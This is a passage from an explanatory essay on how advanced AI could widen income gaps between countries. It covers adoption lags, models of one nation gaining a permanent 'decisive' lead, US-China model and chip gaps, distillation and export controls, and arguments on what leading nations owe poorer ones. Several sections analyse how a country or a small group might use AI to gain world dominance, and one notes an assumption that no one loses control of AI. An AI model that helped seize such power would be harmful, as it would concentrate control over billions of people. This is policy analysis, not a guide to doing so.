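The row for a five-year transition is misleading because it keeps the lag at ten years. If machines became cheap fast enough to automate America in five years, they would also become affordable in Malawi sooner. Under the model's assumptions, the lag should shrink in the same proportion, to a little over three years, and the eventual income ratio would be about 1.7 instead of 5. The greatest danger is that leading economies automate quickly while the lag stays long, which could happen if poor countries were short of power stations or skilled managers as well as affordable machines.

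### What earlier technologies suggest

Latham-Proença bases the ten-year lag mainly on work by the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, who studied how 25 technologies spread through 139 countries over about two centuries. They measured the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in each country. Rich countries also wait, so the difference between fast and slow adopters is a better guide to the lag than the full wait.

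| Technology | Fast adopters | Slow adopters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 3 years | 9 years | 6 years |
| Personal computers | 11 years | 17 years | 6 years |
| Mobile phones | 11 years | 19 years | 8 years |

Fast and slow adopters are those at the 10th and 90th percentiles. All 25 technologies took an average of 42 years to arrive after they were invented, so recent ones have arrived much faster than most.

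Countries also differ in how heavily they use a technology once it arrives. Comin and Mestieri found that non-Western countries used technologies, on average, 47% as much as Western ones. Over the past two centuries, arrival times have become more similar, but the gap in use has widened. They attribute most of the divergence in incomes since the mid-1800s to that gap in use. Latham-Proença therefore adds a few years to the six to eight in the table, and considers lags of 15 or 20 years a serious possibility.

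Africa has adopted some technologies quickly. Many Africans got mobile phones without having had a landline, and by the end of 2024 the continent had about 1.2 billion of the world's 2.1 billion registered mobile money accounts, as Schindler and colleagues report. But mobile money runs on phones people already own. Smartphones took about 15 years to reach half of sub-Saharan Africa, and electricity has spread much more slowly there.

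Ten years therefore seems too long for simple office software and quite possibly too short for farms and factories. Earlier technologies may also be a poor guide, because none offered growth of 18% a year. Businesses and governments would try much harder to adopt AI if the rewards were that large, but the extra effort would not help much where they lacked electricity or foreign currency.

### Followers that never catch up

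Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft of the post, objected that poorer countries often don't catch up at all. Many still lack full access to electricity, generations after rich countries got it. Most countries that did catch up bought their machinery with earnings from cheap-labour exports, and AI might remove that option.

Latham-Proença accepts that it is probably too optimistic to assume AI will eventually boost growth equally everywhere. In his model, a country where machines took over only half of the tasks humans still do would eventually grow by 7.7% a year, while the leaders grew by 18%. The ratio of the leaders' incomes to that country's would nearly triple every ten years for as long as the difference in growth lasted. He argues that this makes it even more important to help poorer countries adopt AI. But if the main problem is that these countries get stuck at partial automation,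 shortening the lag by a year may be worth much less than removing whatever is holding them back.

### If growth is slower

Most mainstream economists expect AI to add only tenths of a percentage point to annual growth. If the boost were half a point, a ten-year lag would leave poorer countries' incomes about 5% lower than they would have been without the lag. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's scenario of rapid AI progress, AI experts expect annual growth of about 5% in 2050. If growth would otherwise be 2%, that is a boost of three points, and a ten-year lag would leave poorer countries' incomes about a quarter lower.

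Schindler and colleagues estimate that AI could raise productivity in sub-Saharan Africa by 0.2% over ten years under current conditions. With much faster adoption, the gain could be 2.1%, and GDP could be about 4% higher. These estimates assume that AI affects a limited share of jobs, and similar methods can produce very different results. For the United States, Daron Acemoglu estimated a gain of about 0.7% over ten years, while two other economists using his approach with more optimistic assumptions got up to 6%.

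Latham-Proença replies that these forecasters do not assume full automation, and that people who expected rapid progress in AI have been more accurate over the past five years than sceptics. This track record is a good reason to expect very capable AI but weaker evidence about economic growth, which also depends on construction, regulation and what people want to buy.

Slow adoption need not prevent fast growth in the leading nations. Tom Cunningham (2026) considers an economy whose potential output doubles every year, a rate few economists expect, and whose actual output takes 20 years to close half of any gap with potential. After five years, potential output would be 32 times its starting level and actual output only about 2.3 times, but that is still average growth of about 18% a year. If another country closed half the gap in five years instead of 20, its output would be nearly six times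 its starting level after the same five years.

A more serious problem is that Coefficient Giving's estimates assume robots will be able to do most physical work. Latham-Proença concedes that if AI automated only mental work, his main point would become "much less important". Growth in the leading economies would level off sooner, and poorer countries could specialise in physical goods for export, as they have before.

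### Trade, regulation and help from AI itself

The model leaves out trade. Rapid growth in America and China would increase demand for imports, which could help poorer countries grow before they automated anything. Latham-Proença expects this to help tourist destinations and exporters of minerals and energy, but not most manufacturers. He sees no reason for Ethiopia's garment industry to become more competitive if robots could sew. *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) also finds that countries need to adopt AI themselves to stay competitive, especially in the industries it affects most. The paper does find a benefit for countries that adopt less AI, because knowledge from abroad can help them adopt more.

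Trade could also bring poor countries cheap electric cars and new medicines. Latham-Proença replies that people still need an income to buy them, and that they could buy more if AI reached them sooner.

Regulation might also narrow the gap if unions and governments in rich countries restricted AI while poorer countries allowed it. Latham-Proença thinks competition between the United States, China and Europe will discourage strict rules, and that any such rules would benefit Gulf states and richer middle-income countries such as Russia more than the poorest countries. Narrowing the gap this way would not necessarily help the poor. If rules delayed automation in America by three years and changed nothing in Malawi, the gap between the two countries would shrink without making Malawi any richer.

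The most hopeful objection is that AI could shorten the lag. A Nigerian chemical plant that cannot find enough engineers might rely on an AI model for advice. This applies the World Bank's argument about scarce expertise to industry. Latham-Proença hopes it is right but doubts that advice can overcome expensive machines, low wages and unreliable power. Such advice would probably help most in middle-income countries that already have factories and electricity but are short of specialists.

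### After the transition

In the central scenario, the gap stops widening after 25 years, but nothing in the model then closes it. If growth stayed high everywhere, people in the delayed countries would keep earning a fifth of what they could have earned without the delay. If the boost from AI faded instead, the delayed countries would still be growing quickly when the leaders slowed down, and would eventually close the gap caused by the delay. If growth in the leading economies kept accelerating, the gap would keep widening.

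Poorer countries could also grow faster than the leaders after the transition and catch up while growth remained high everywhere. Latham-Proença thinks this would require growth to depend mainly on ideas that anyone can copy for free. If it depended instead on robots, factories and power stations, poorer countries would have to buy or build them, and the people who already owned them would have a long head start.

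## Whether one country's lead could become permanent

In Latham-Proença's model, followers get the same technology as the leaders, but later. A lead could become permanent if being ahead made a country grow faster. Followers would then fall further behind each year, even if they made no mistakes. That could happen to rich countries such as Germany, and to whichever of the United States and China came second.

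In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, which a country or group has if its technology and other strengths are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Better weapons are the obvious way to gain this advantage. Economic growth might also lead to it, because a country that produced nearly all the world's output could outspend its rivals on weapons without having attacked anyone.

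### Growth that speeds up with size

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson sets war aside and asks whether the economy of the country that leads in AI could outgrow all others combined. He calls the post speculative and treats its conclusions as tentative.

Economies have recently grown at roughly constant rates. If the American economy is eight times as large as Britain's and both grow by 2% a year, it stays eight times as large. Davidson thinks this could change once AI and robots do both mental and physical work. A country could then invest its output in making more AI workers, which would produce more output, which would pay for more workers. Its growth rate would rise as its economy got larger:

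Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is the number of years, and k is a constant that is the same for every country. An economy's growth rate at any moment is k times its current output. If k is 0.0012, an economy with an output of 25 starts out growing at 3% a year, and one with an output of 20 at 2.4%.

| Year | Larger economy | Its growth rate | Smaller economy | Its growth rate | Ratio |
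|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 3% | 20 | 2.4% | 1.25 |
| 10 | 36 | 4.3% | 26 | 3.2% | 1.4 |
| 20 | 62 | 7.5% | 38 | 4.6% | 1.6 |
| 30 | 250 | 30% | 71 | 8.6% | 3.5 |
| 33 | 2,500 | 300% | 96 | 12% | 26 |

The larger country pulls away only because it started larger, since neither has better technology or policies than the other. For the first 20 years the change is easy to miss. Shortly after year 33 the formula gives infinite output, so growth would have to slow before then. Davidson's argument needs only a period of very fast growth, with output doubling at least every couple of years. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

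### Trade and self-sufficiency

Davidson's first objection to his own argument is that the formula treats each country as if it grew alone, even though countries trade. Countries that trade freely grow more like a single large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if the other countries traded with one another, they would form a bloc three times its size and outgrow it. A country or bloc would have to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world.

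Davidson thinks a leader in AI could plausibly reach that level. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he reckons that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. (Starting from a 25% share, the figure would be 73% if American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

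His second objection is that no country can make everything it needs. Without ASML, for example, the United States would have to rediscover how to build the machines that print advanced chips. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts output everywhere to a third of its previous level. At 3% annual growth, a country would need 37 years to recover. If output doubled every year, it would need only about 19 months, which a government might accept in order to gain dominance. The government could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

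This reply assumes that ending trade would reduce everyone's output by the same proportion. Suppose instead that the leader produces 60% of world output, and that ending trade would cut its output to a third of the previous level but everyone else's only to half. The two sides would then produce the same amount, and the leader would have lost its advantage. It would therefore need to know in advance how heavily it depended on Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chip factories.

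### Copying the leader

Davidson is most convinced by the objection that followers can copy the leader, as Japan and China did during their catch-up growth in the twentieth century. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a chart showing how performance rose as the model used more compute to answer. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build.

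A foreign buyer can take a robot apart to copy it, and a foreign developer can train a model on the answers of a rival's AI service. To stop this copying, the leading country's government would have to block many sales that its companies wanted to make, and each blocked sale would make the country poorer in the short run. Companies would have little reason to hold back voluntarily, because a company that refused to sell would lose the business to a competitor and the technology would spread anyway.

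Much of the new industry might be outside the United States from the start. AI can design a robot, but building one takes factories, workers and raw materials, most of which are abroad. Davidson imagines American AI teaching workers in Germany to make robots in existing factories. American companies might take much of the profit, but the robots would be in Germany, where the government could tax them and local engineers could study them.

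Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it had more than half of world output and made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He is unsure whether any country would try. Shutting out other democracies would conflict with many American values. He thinks the effort is most likely if the United States and its allies extended their controls on chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries, or if a small group seized power. A bloc led by China could do the same if China took the lead.

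### The precedent, and resources in space

A bloc that outgrew everyone else would also set a dangerous precedent for its own members. Suppose 100 people each control an equal share of output. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might prefer not to form the bloc at all. Davidson doubts that this would hold a leader back, because a shared ideology could keep allies together and a national government could stop its own regions from breaking away. The second reason applies only to a single country, which is less likely than a bloc to have half of world output.

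Resources in space could make a temporary lead permanent. Without them, the leader would eventually reach the limits of technology and stop growing, and the others would catch up. But less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country with 90% of world output claimed 90% of the solar system's energy while it was ahead, followers could not gain that energy by copying its technology. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of output could take nearly everything.

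### Whether secrets would still leak

Some critics think Davidson overestimates how much other countries could copy from the leader. They argue that technology has always leaked through people. Employees change jobs, spies recruit them, and engineers study a competitor's product to work out how to make it. If AI did the research, few people, or perhaps none, would know the important details and be worth recruiting as spies' sources. A country with much better AI would also be harder to hack.

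Copying might also be too slow to matter. If AI made research 100 times faster, the leader would make 50 years of ordinary progress in six months. A foreign company that took six months to copy a new product would then be selling something decades out of date. By this argument, even a small country with a large enough head start could outgrow the rest, provided nobody attacked or blockaded it.

The weak point in the argument for a permanent lead is the assumption that other countries would copy the leader's products at human speed. Those countries would have AI too, even if it was worse or rented from the leader, and copying a product should be easier than inventing it. Companies in the leading country would still want to sell abroad, and selling a product reveals a lot about it.

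Much depends on how fast factories can multiply relative to the length of the lead. If industrial capital doubles every year, a six-month lead gives the leader about 1.4 times as much as a follower on the same path. If it doubles every month, the same lead gives the leader 64 times as much. When Davidson wrote the post, he expected a doubling time of about a year just after AGI, but he later wrote that faster doubling was more plausible than he had thought. He also considers a single company that owns $1 trillion of physical capital, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. The company would overtake everyone else within nine months if its capital doubled monthly, but would need nearly nine years if it doubled yearly.

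### RAND's model of a lead that feeds on itself

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, models when a lead fades and when it grows. A decisive economic advantage is a lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance. The lead could start quite small, and the leader need not want to dominate anyone.

Sytsma tracks three gaps between a leading bloc and a following one. The technology gap is in how productive their AI is, the deployment gap is in how much AI work their economies use, and the hardware gap is in how many chips, data centres and power supplies they have for running it.

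Each gap widens the others. A bloc that uses more AI learns from experience and improves it, and better AI is worth using more widely. Wider use raises income, which pays for more hardware, which allows still wider use. Copying and competition, however, tend to close each gap.

When hardware is plentiful and the leader's initial head start has ended, two equations describe what happens:

yearly change in x = λ₁x + βz

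yearly change in z = ρx + λ₂z

Here x is the technology gap and z is the deployment gap, both in logarithms, so a value of 0.10 means a lead of about 10%. λ₁ and λ₂ are the rates at which the gaps correct themselves, and they are negative if copying closes them. β measures how much wider use improves the technology, and ρ measures how much better technology widens use. The gaps shrink only if λ₁ and λ₂ are both negative and:

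λ₁ × λ₂ > β × ρ

In Sytsma's "scaling wall" scenario, AI progress slows and followers catch up. Both self-correcting rates are −0.25. If the leader is 10% ahead in both technology and deployment, its technology lead loses 2.5 points a year to copying and regains 0.5 points from wider use (β = 0.05). Its deployment lead loses 2.5 points a year and regains 1 point (ρ = 0.1), so both leads shrink.

In the "flywheel" scenario, copying is also fairly fast, with both rates at −0.2, but β and ρ are both 0.9. A 10% lead loses 2 points a year and gains 9, so it grows. This can happen even if the leader's AI doesn't improve itself, as long as it benefits enough from being used.

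### When hardware is scarce

If the leader doesn't have enough chips to run all the AI it wants, hardware limits deployment. With capital that adjusts quickly, the main condition for the gaps to shrink becomes:

λ₁ × (λ₃ + μ) > β × μ

λ₃ is the rate at which the hardware gap corrects itself, and μ measures how strongly extra income adds to hardware. The table applies both conditions to Sytsma's scenarios. The gaps shrink where the first number in a cell is larger than the second.

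| Scenario | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.0625 against 0.005: shrink | 0.06 against 0.0005: shrink |
| Stable gap | 0.0225 against 0.08: grow | 0.015 against 0.01: shrink slowly |
| Flywheel | 0.04 against 0.81: grow | 0.02 against 0.09: grow |

In the "stable gap" scenario, the lead stops growing only when hardware is scarce, and even then the gaps take about 30 years to halve. In the flywheel scenario, the gaps grow whether or not hardware is scarce. Measured in logarithms, they double about once a year when hardware is plentiful and every four to five years when it is scarce.

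A shortage of chips and power can protect the follower for a while. But if the leader spends its extra income on chips and power stations, the shortage becomes a barrier that only the richer side can afford to overcome. In Sytsma's fourth scenario, an "intelligence explosion", better AI speeds up AI research. λ₁ is then positive, so the technology gap widens even if deployment and hardware add nothing to it.

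### What happened in 4,000 simulations

Nobody knows the real values of these rates, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader started 3, 6, 12 or 24 months ahead in technology, deployment and hardware, and this head start then faded. Investment responded quickly to higher productivity in half the runs and slowly in the other half.

After 20 years, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's in about 51% of runs. If the two start with equal incomes, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to open a gap that size. In another 28% of runs, the gap was also widening, but the leader was only about 30% richer on average. In the remaining 21%, the gap was closing.

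| Head start | Hundredfold gap, fast investment | Hundredfold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

A longer head start made an extreme gap more common, but the gaps closed in 20% to 24% of runs regardless of its length. In the model, the feedbacks determine whether a lead grows or fades, while the head start mainly affects how far the leader has got by year 20.

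The 51% is the share of runs that reached a hundredfold gap, not the probability of one, and it depends on the range of values Sytsma chose for λ₁. Of those 2,024 runs, 1,942 had a positive λ₁, meaning that a lead in AI technology fed on itself. Sytsma drew λ₁ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of runs had a positive value and could not converge. About 78% of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the others. Someone who put the chance of a positive λ₁ at 10%, and changed nothing else, would get about 13% instead of 51%.

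The upper limit of 0.50 is partly a guess. Sytsma starts from estimates that AI software improves by about 1.4 log units a year and that automating the research could quadruple that rate. He assumes that half of the improvement matters for productivity and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up after rivals have copied the rest. If the leader kept only an eighth, the limit would be about 0.26.

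Of the other 82 runs with a hundredfold gap, 80 came from reinvesting income in hardware and two from the flywheel alone. As deployment grows, the leader usually runs short of chips, so learning from use rarely produces a gap that large without the money to build more data centres.

### Acting early

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do after the leader had become five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its research and its building of hardware. "Ecosystem containment" limits how widely other countries use the leader's AI, through standards and purchasing rules. The table shows how often each strategy prevented a hundredfold gap.

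| Strategy | Strength | AI progress feeds on itself | It does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When progress fed on itself, even strong denial usually delayed the hundredfold gap by only about a year. It prevented about a quarter of these gaps if the follower began early, but its success rate fell quickly as the lead grew. When progress did not feed on itself, strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points, though weaker versions became less effective if the follower waited. The right-hand column is based on only about 80 runs.

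Most lagging nations could not carry out full-stack denial, since few of them make anything that the leader's chip industry needs. The simulations also test restrictions that a follower places on a leader, but most chip controls today are imposed by the leader. In the model, a permanent lead becomes more likely when the leader slows its rival's progress in catching up.

### What the model leaves out

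The model's two blocs do not trade goods, so it leaves out one of Davidson's main reasons to doubt a permanent lead. Sytsma also assumes that AI can replace people in every job and that nobody loses control of it. An appendix shows that a decisive advantage remains possible even if AI replaces people imperfectly, though the advantage might take longer to develop.

The feedback rates stay constant throughout each run. In reality, a follower might copy faster as it fell further behind, because there would be more to copy. Sytsma notes that this could turn endless divergence into a very large but finite gap. He also says no historical evidence exists for β and ρ, the feedbacks that drive the flywheel, so he drew both from the full range between 0 and 1.

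Sytsma also uses "decisive" more loosely than Bostrom does. A trailing country could still have nuclear weapons, allies or something the leader needs, and Sytsma takes no position on whether economic dominance would bring political or military control. The model is most useful for identifying what to measure, such as how quickly followers match a leader's technology. Competition between American and Chinese developers provides some evidence on that.

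### How far Chinese models trail

Chinese models were 6% behind American ones in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to Bloomberg Intelligence figures in ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The state-owned newspaper China Daily reported in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that the gap was around 3% by October. Stanford HAI had already found a gap of 2.7% in March, so these sources are probably measuring slightly different things.

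Mozilla estimated that China's open-weight models were about four months behind the American frontier, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Strait's estimate for open models was slightly longer, at five to seven months.

A model can be nearly level with its rivals on general tests and far behind on a skill that matters for military power, such as cyberattack. In July, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI was promoting Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) quoted analysts who thought it could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks". Four days later, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 had scored 32.2% on cyberattack tasks in tests by the American and British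 governments, while the top American models averaged 76.2%.

Copying also goes in both directions. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. This makes it harder for either country to keep a lead to itself.

A lag of a few months suggests that AI technology currently spreads very fast, which is evidence against a permanent lead. But this evidence comes from a period when people still directed much of the research, published some of it and sold access to the results. If progress became ten times faster, the same four-month lag would leave the follower as far behind as a lag of more than three years would today.

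### The dispute over distillation

One way to catch up is distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. The student's developer asks the teacher many questions, keeps the best answers and trains the student on them. The developer can then reuse an expensive answer from an American model as often as it likes.

*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) presents the findings of a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and official documents. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Companies have since automated much of this process, known as distillation. The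 Chinese government encourages distillation in general as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but its documents contain no instruction to distil American models.

In July, American officials warned Chinese regulators that some distillation of American models could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side called distillation a standard technique. It said it was open to acting against theft but made no firm commitments. In September, American authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. On 16 November, the American government said it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips.

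Distillation is not illegal, and developers in many countries use it, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know how Chinese developers work disagreed and said that better engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered. None of the three was neutral, and Reuters did not measure how much each factor contributed.

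Distillation has limits that affect whether a lead could last. It can transfer selected skills, but it cannot reproduce everything the teacher model can do or remove the need for advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too heavily could discourage original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. Distillation also requires access to the teacher, so an American company could stop rivals from distilling its best model by keeping it for internal use, though it would lose the revenue from selling access.

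### Chips and export controls

Chips are much harder to copy than models. The United States restricts sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines needed to make them. China's leading designer of AI chips, Huawei, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with roughly 6 million for Nvidia, according to the Epoch AI analysis *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). Huawei's main chip for 2026 has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. Huawei will therefore produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia that year, and Somala and Bye expect it to remain about four years behind until 2030.

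The controls contribute to this in two ways. Without the best chip-printing machines, Huawei's manufacturer cannot fit as many circuits on each chip, and China is unlikely to produce such machines itself before 2030. Huawei is also short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which would give it about 100 times Huawei's output of computing power. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach about 11% of Nvidia's output.

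Selling China finished chips would narrow the gap faster. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more AI computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028. This fits Somala and Bye's figures. Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 each do about half the work of an H100, and an H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so three million H200s would equal about four years of Huawei's production at the 2026 rate.

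An importing government can also block purchases. Earlier in 2026, Washington licensed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips on condition that Chinese buyers used them only inside China, but Beijing had told its technology companies to use Nvidia chips mainly abroad. Nvidia had shipped none of these chips when Tom's Hardware published *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. The hardware gap is therefore partly China's own choice, perhaps because buying American chips would slow the growth of its own industry.

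### One data centre in Inner Mongolia

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to a November estimate for Epoch AI (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*). Cottier and Bye searched widely for Chinese AI data centres and found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

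Huawei does not publish how many chips Horinger contains, so Cottier and Bye estimated the number from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on the roofs to estimate how much heat these could remove, and therefore how much electricity the computers could use. They then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips filled the buildings. They estimated that Horinger holds about 105,000 newer chips and 8,000 older ones, which together have the computing power of about 81,000 H100s. Their 90% range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2's computing power.

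Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects an increase to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, which would still be about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

Comparing single sites can exaggerate the difference between the two countries, because China might spread its chips over more buildings. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports total data-centre capacity of more than 24 gigawatts in China and 56 in the United States, which gives China over 40% as much. But these totals include ordinary servers and measure electrical power, and Chinese AI chips do less computing per watt. Epoch AI's older count of AI clusters, which gave China about a fifth of America's computing power, is probably closer to the truth than either 7% or 40%.

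If Chinese developers can match American models within months but China has a fifth of the compute, the United States' lead today is mostly in how much AI it can run. That lead matters less while AI mainly assists people. If AI did most work, the number of AI workers in a country would depend on its chips, and with equally good models the United States would have an AI workforce about five times as large as China's. Sytsma's hardware loop would then become the main danger, because the larger workforce would earn more money to buy chips.

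Other countries may have less choice of chips than of models. In September, Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because demand in China exceeded supply, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). A government in Africa or Latin America can download Kimi K3, but at one byte per parameter its weights take up 2,800 gigabytes, the combined memory of 35 H100s. For now, a country that wants to run the model within its borders will probably need American chips.

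## What leading nations owe the others

AI could make every country richer and still enrich the leading nations far more than the rest. That would raise two questions about fairness that people often confuse. The first is whether a wider gap is bad if nobody has become poorer, and the second is whether the people who build AI owe everyone else a share of the gains. The answer to one doesn't settle the other. For example, someone could think the gap harmless but still want developers to pay for the public knowledge they used.

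### A gap that widens while everyone gains

Suppose income per person doubles in a poor country, from $2,000 to $4,000, and grows tenfold in a leading one, from $75,000 to $750,000. The leading country goes from being 37.5 times as rich as the poor one to 187.5 times as rich.

If only absolute living standards matter, a change that doubles a poor country's income and more than doubles the leader's is good for both. People in the poor country can buy twice as much food, medicine and schooling. If the leader's income had only doubled, the ratio between the two would have stayed the same, but people in the poor country would have been no better off for it.

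An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) supports this view. In it, the lost island of Atlantis rises from the sea into a perfectly just world. Each Atlantean owns a few diamonds and is much richer than the average person elsewhere. If equality mattered in itself, the island's appearance would make the world unjust, and the Atlanteans would have to share their diamonds with people they had never met. Many philosophers find that hard to believe.

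Others think what matters is whether everyone has enough. The American philosopher John Rawls, whose 1971 book *A Theory of Justice* shaped most of the modern debate, thought that well-governed countries must help those that are too poor or badly run to maintain decent institutions. This help might be advice and training more than money. In his view, the duty ends once every country has such institutions, even if large gaps in wealth remain.

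An average of $4,000 a year is about $11 a day, well above the $3 a day that the World Bank uses to define extreme poverty, but many people can fall far below an average. Suppose that the poor country has 20 million people and that a quarter of them are $1 a day short of the minimum. Making up the difference would cost about $1.8 billion a year, which would be less than 0.001% of the income of a leader with 340 million people. Under this position, a very rich country therefore owes very little, unless the standard for "enough" rises.

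The gap may also matter because wealth buys power. If the two countries had equal populations, 3% of the leader's income would have been slightly more than the poor country's entire income before AI, and more than five times as much afterwards. A leader that spent 3% of its income on its armed forces could become far more threatening to a neighbour, even though the neighbour's income had doubled.

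Philosophers in the republican tradition use the word "domination" for being subject to someone else's power to interfere at will. A slave whose owner never interferes is still unfree, because the owner could interfere at any time. On this view, a country can suffer from the gap between itself and a leading nation even if the leader never threatens it. Binding rules on how the leader may use its power could help, even if incomes remain unequal.

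Rawls accepted that inequality between countries is unjust if it prevents them from dealing with one another as equals, for example when they negotiate treaties. He thought inequality was unlikely to do this among well-governed countries. He also believed that a country's wealth depends mainly on its political culture and institutions, so it would be wrong to make one country pay for another's choices about saving or education. That argument is less convincing if a country's wealth depends on whether it was first to develop advanced AI, because a country like Malawi could hardly have done so by saving more.

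For AI, the argument about power seems the strongest reason to worry about the gap. A leader in AI could gain control over other nations by supplying services their economies could not do without, whereas the Atlanteans' diamonds gave them no control over anyone.

### Forceps and seat belts

In the early 1600s, the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births. To protect their business, they kept the instrument secret for more than three generations. The Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn demonstrated a similar device of his own in 1723, and within a decade forceps had become part of standard medical practice. In 1813, a visitor to the Chamberlens' old house in Essex found three pairs under the floorboards.

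Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, invented the three-point seat belt in 1959. It halved the rate of injury in car accidents. Volvo let other carmakers use the patent without paying royalties, and the design has since saved an estimated 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, use this contrast to show how much can depend on an inventor's decision to share. But Volvo's decision was easier than an AI developer's would be. Volvo made its money from cars, and its competitors could copy the seat belt cheaply. A developer that gave away its best model might lose its main source of income, and many people would still lack the chips to run it.

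Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give five arguments that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, which they define as technology that could transform many parts of life and create enormous value. A theoretical opportunity to benefit is not enough, so a free chatbot would not satisfy the claim of someone without electricity. Shares need not be equal, and inventors may receive more. Both philosophers work at Google DeepMind, one of the leading AI developers, though the paper gives their own views.

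### Human rights

The human rights argument starts from the premise that everyone has a right to basics such as food, health care and education, and that others have a duty to help people who lack them. If a technology is the only or best feasible way to provide one of these basics, the people who need it have a claim to it. In an epidemic, for instance, the need for a drug can override its owner's right to exclusive control. Article 27 of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights also gives everyone a right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits".

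The argument covers only technologies that matter for these rights, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that most uses of AI do not yet meet the strict test of necessity. They also concede that the claim no longer applies once people have the basics. But what counts as basic can change, so the right to education might come to include excellent tutoring if AI made it almost free.

It is also unclear who has to provide the help. Many philosophers think the duty falls first on a person's own government and passes to foreign governments or companies only if that government fails. A developer could then owe a great deal to people in a collapsing state and much less to equally poor people whose government could help them.

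### Great benefits at small cost

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's argument from beneficence starts from the premise that people should do something extraordinarily good if it requires little sacrifice. This is weaker than strict consequentialism, which holds that everyone must always do whatever produces the best overall result, a view many people find too demanding. Developers can often do enormous good by spreading the benefits of their technology, so the argument concludes that they should do this when the sacrifice is small.

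This applies to any benefit, and would even in a world without poverty. The difficulty is that building advanced AI takes a huge amount of money and effort. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that this is small relative to the possible gains, but acknowledge that some philosophers think the absolute amount matters too.

Those philosophers have a point, because spending $100 billion is a large sacrifice even if it brings others $10 trillion in benefits. The argument is stronger for a model that already exists, because letting one more clinic use it costs far less than training it did.

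### The luck of birthplace

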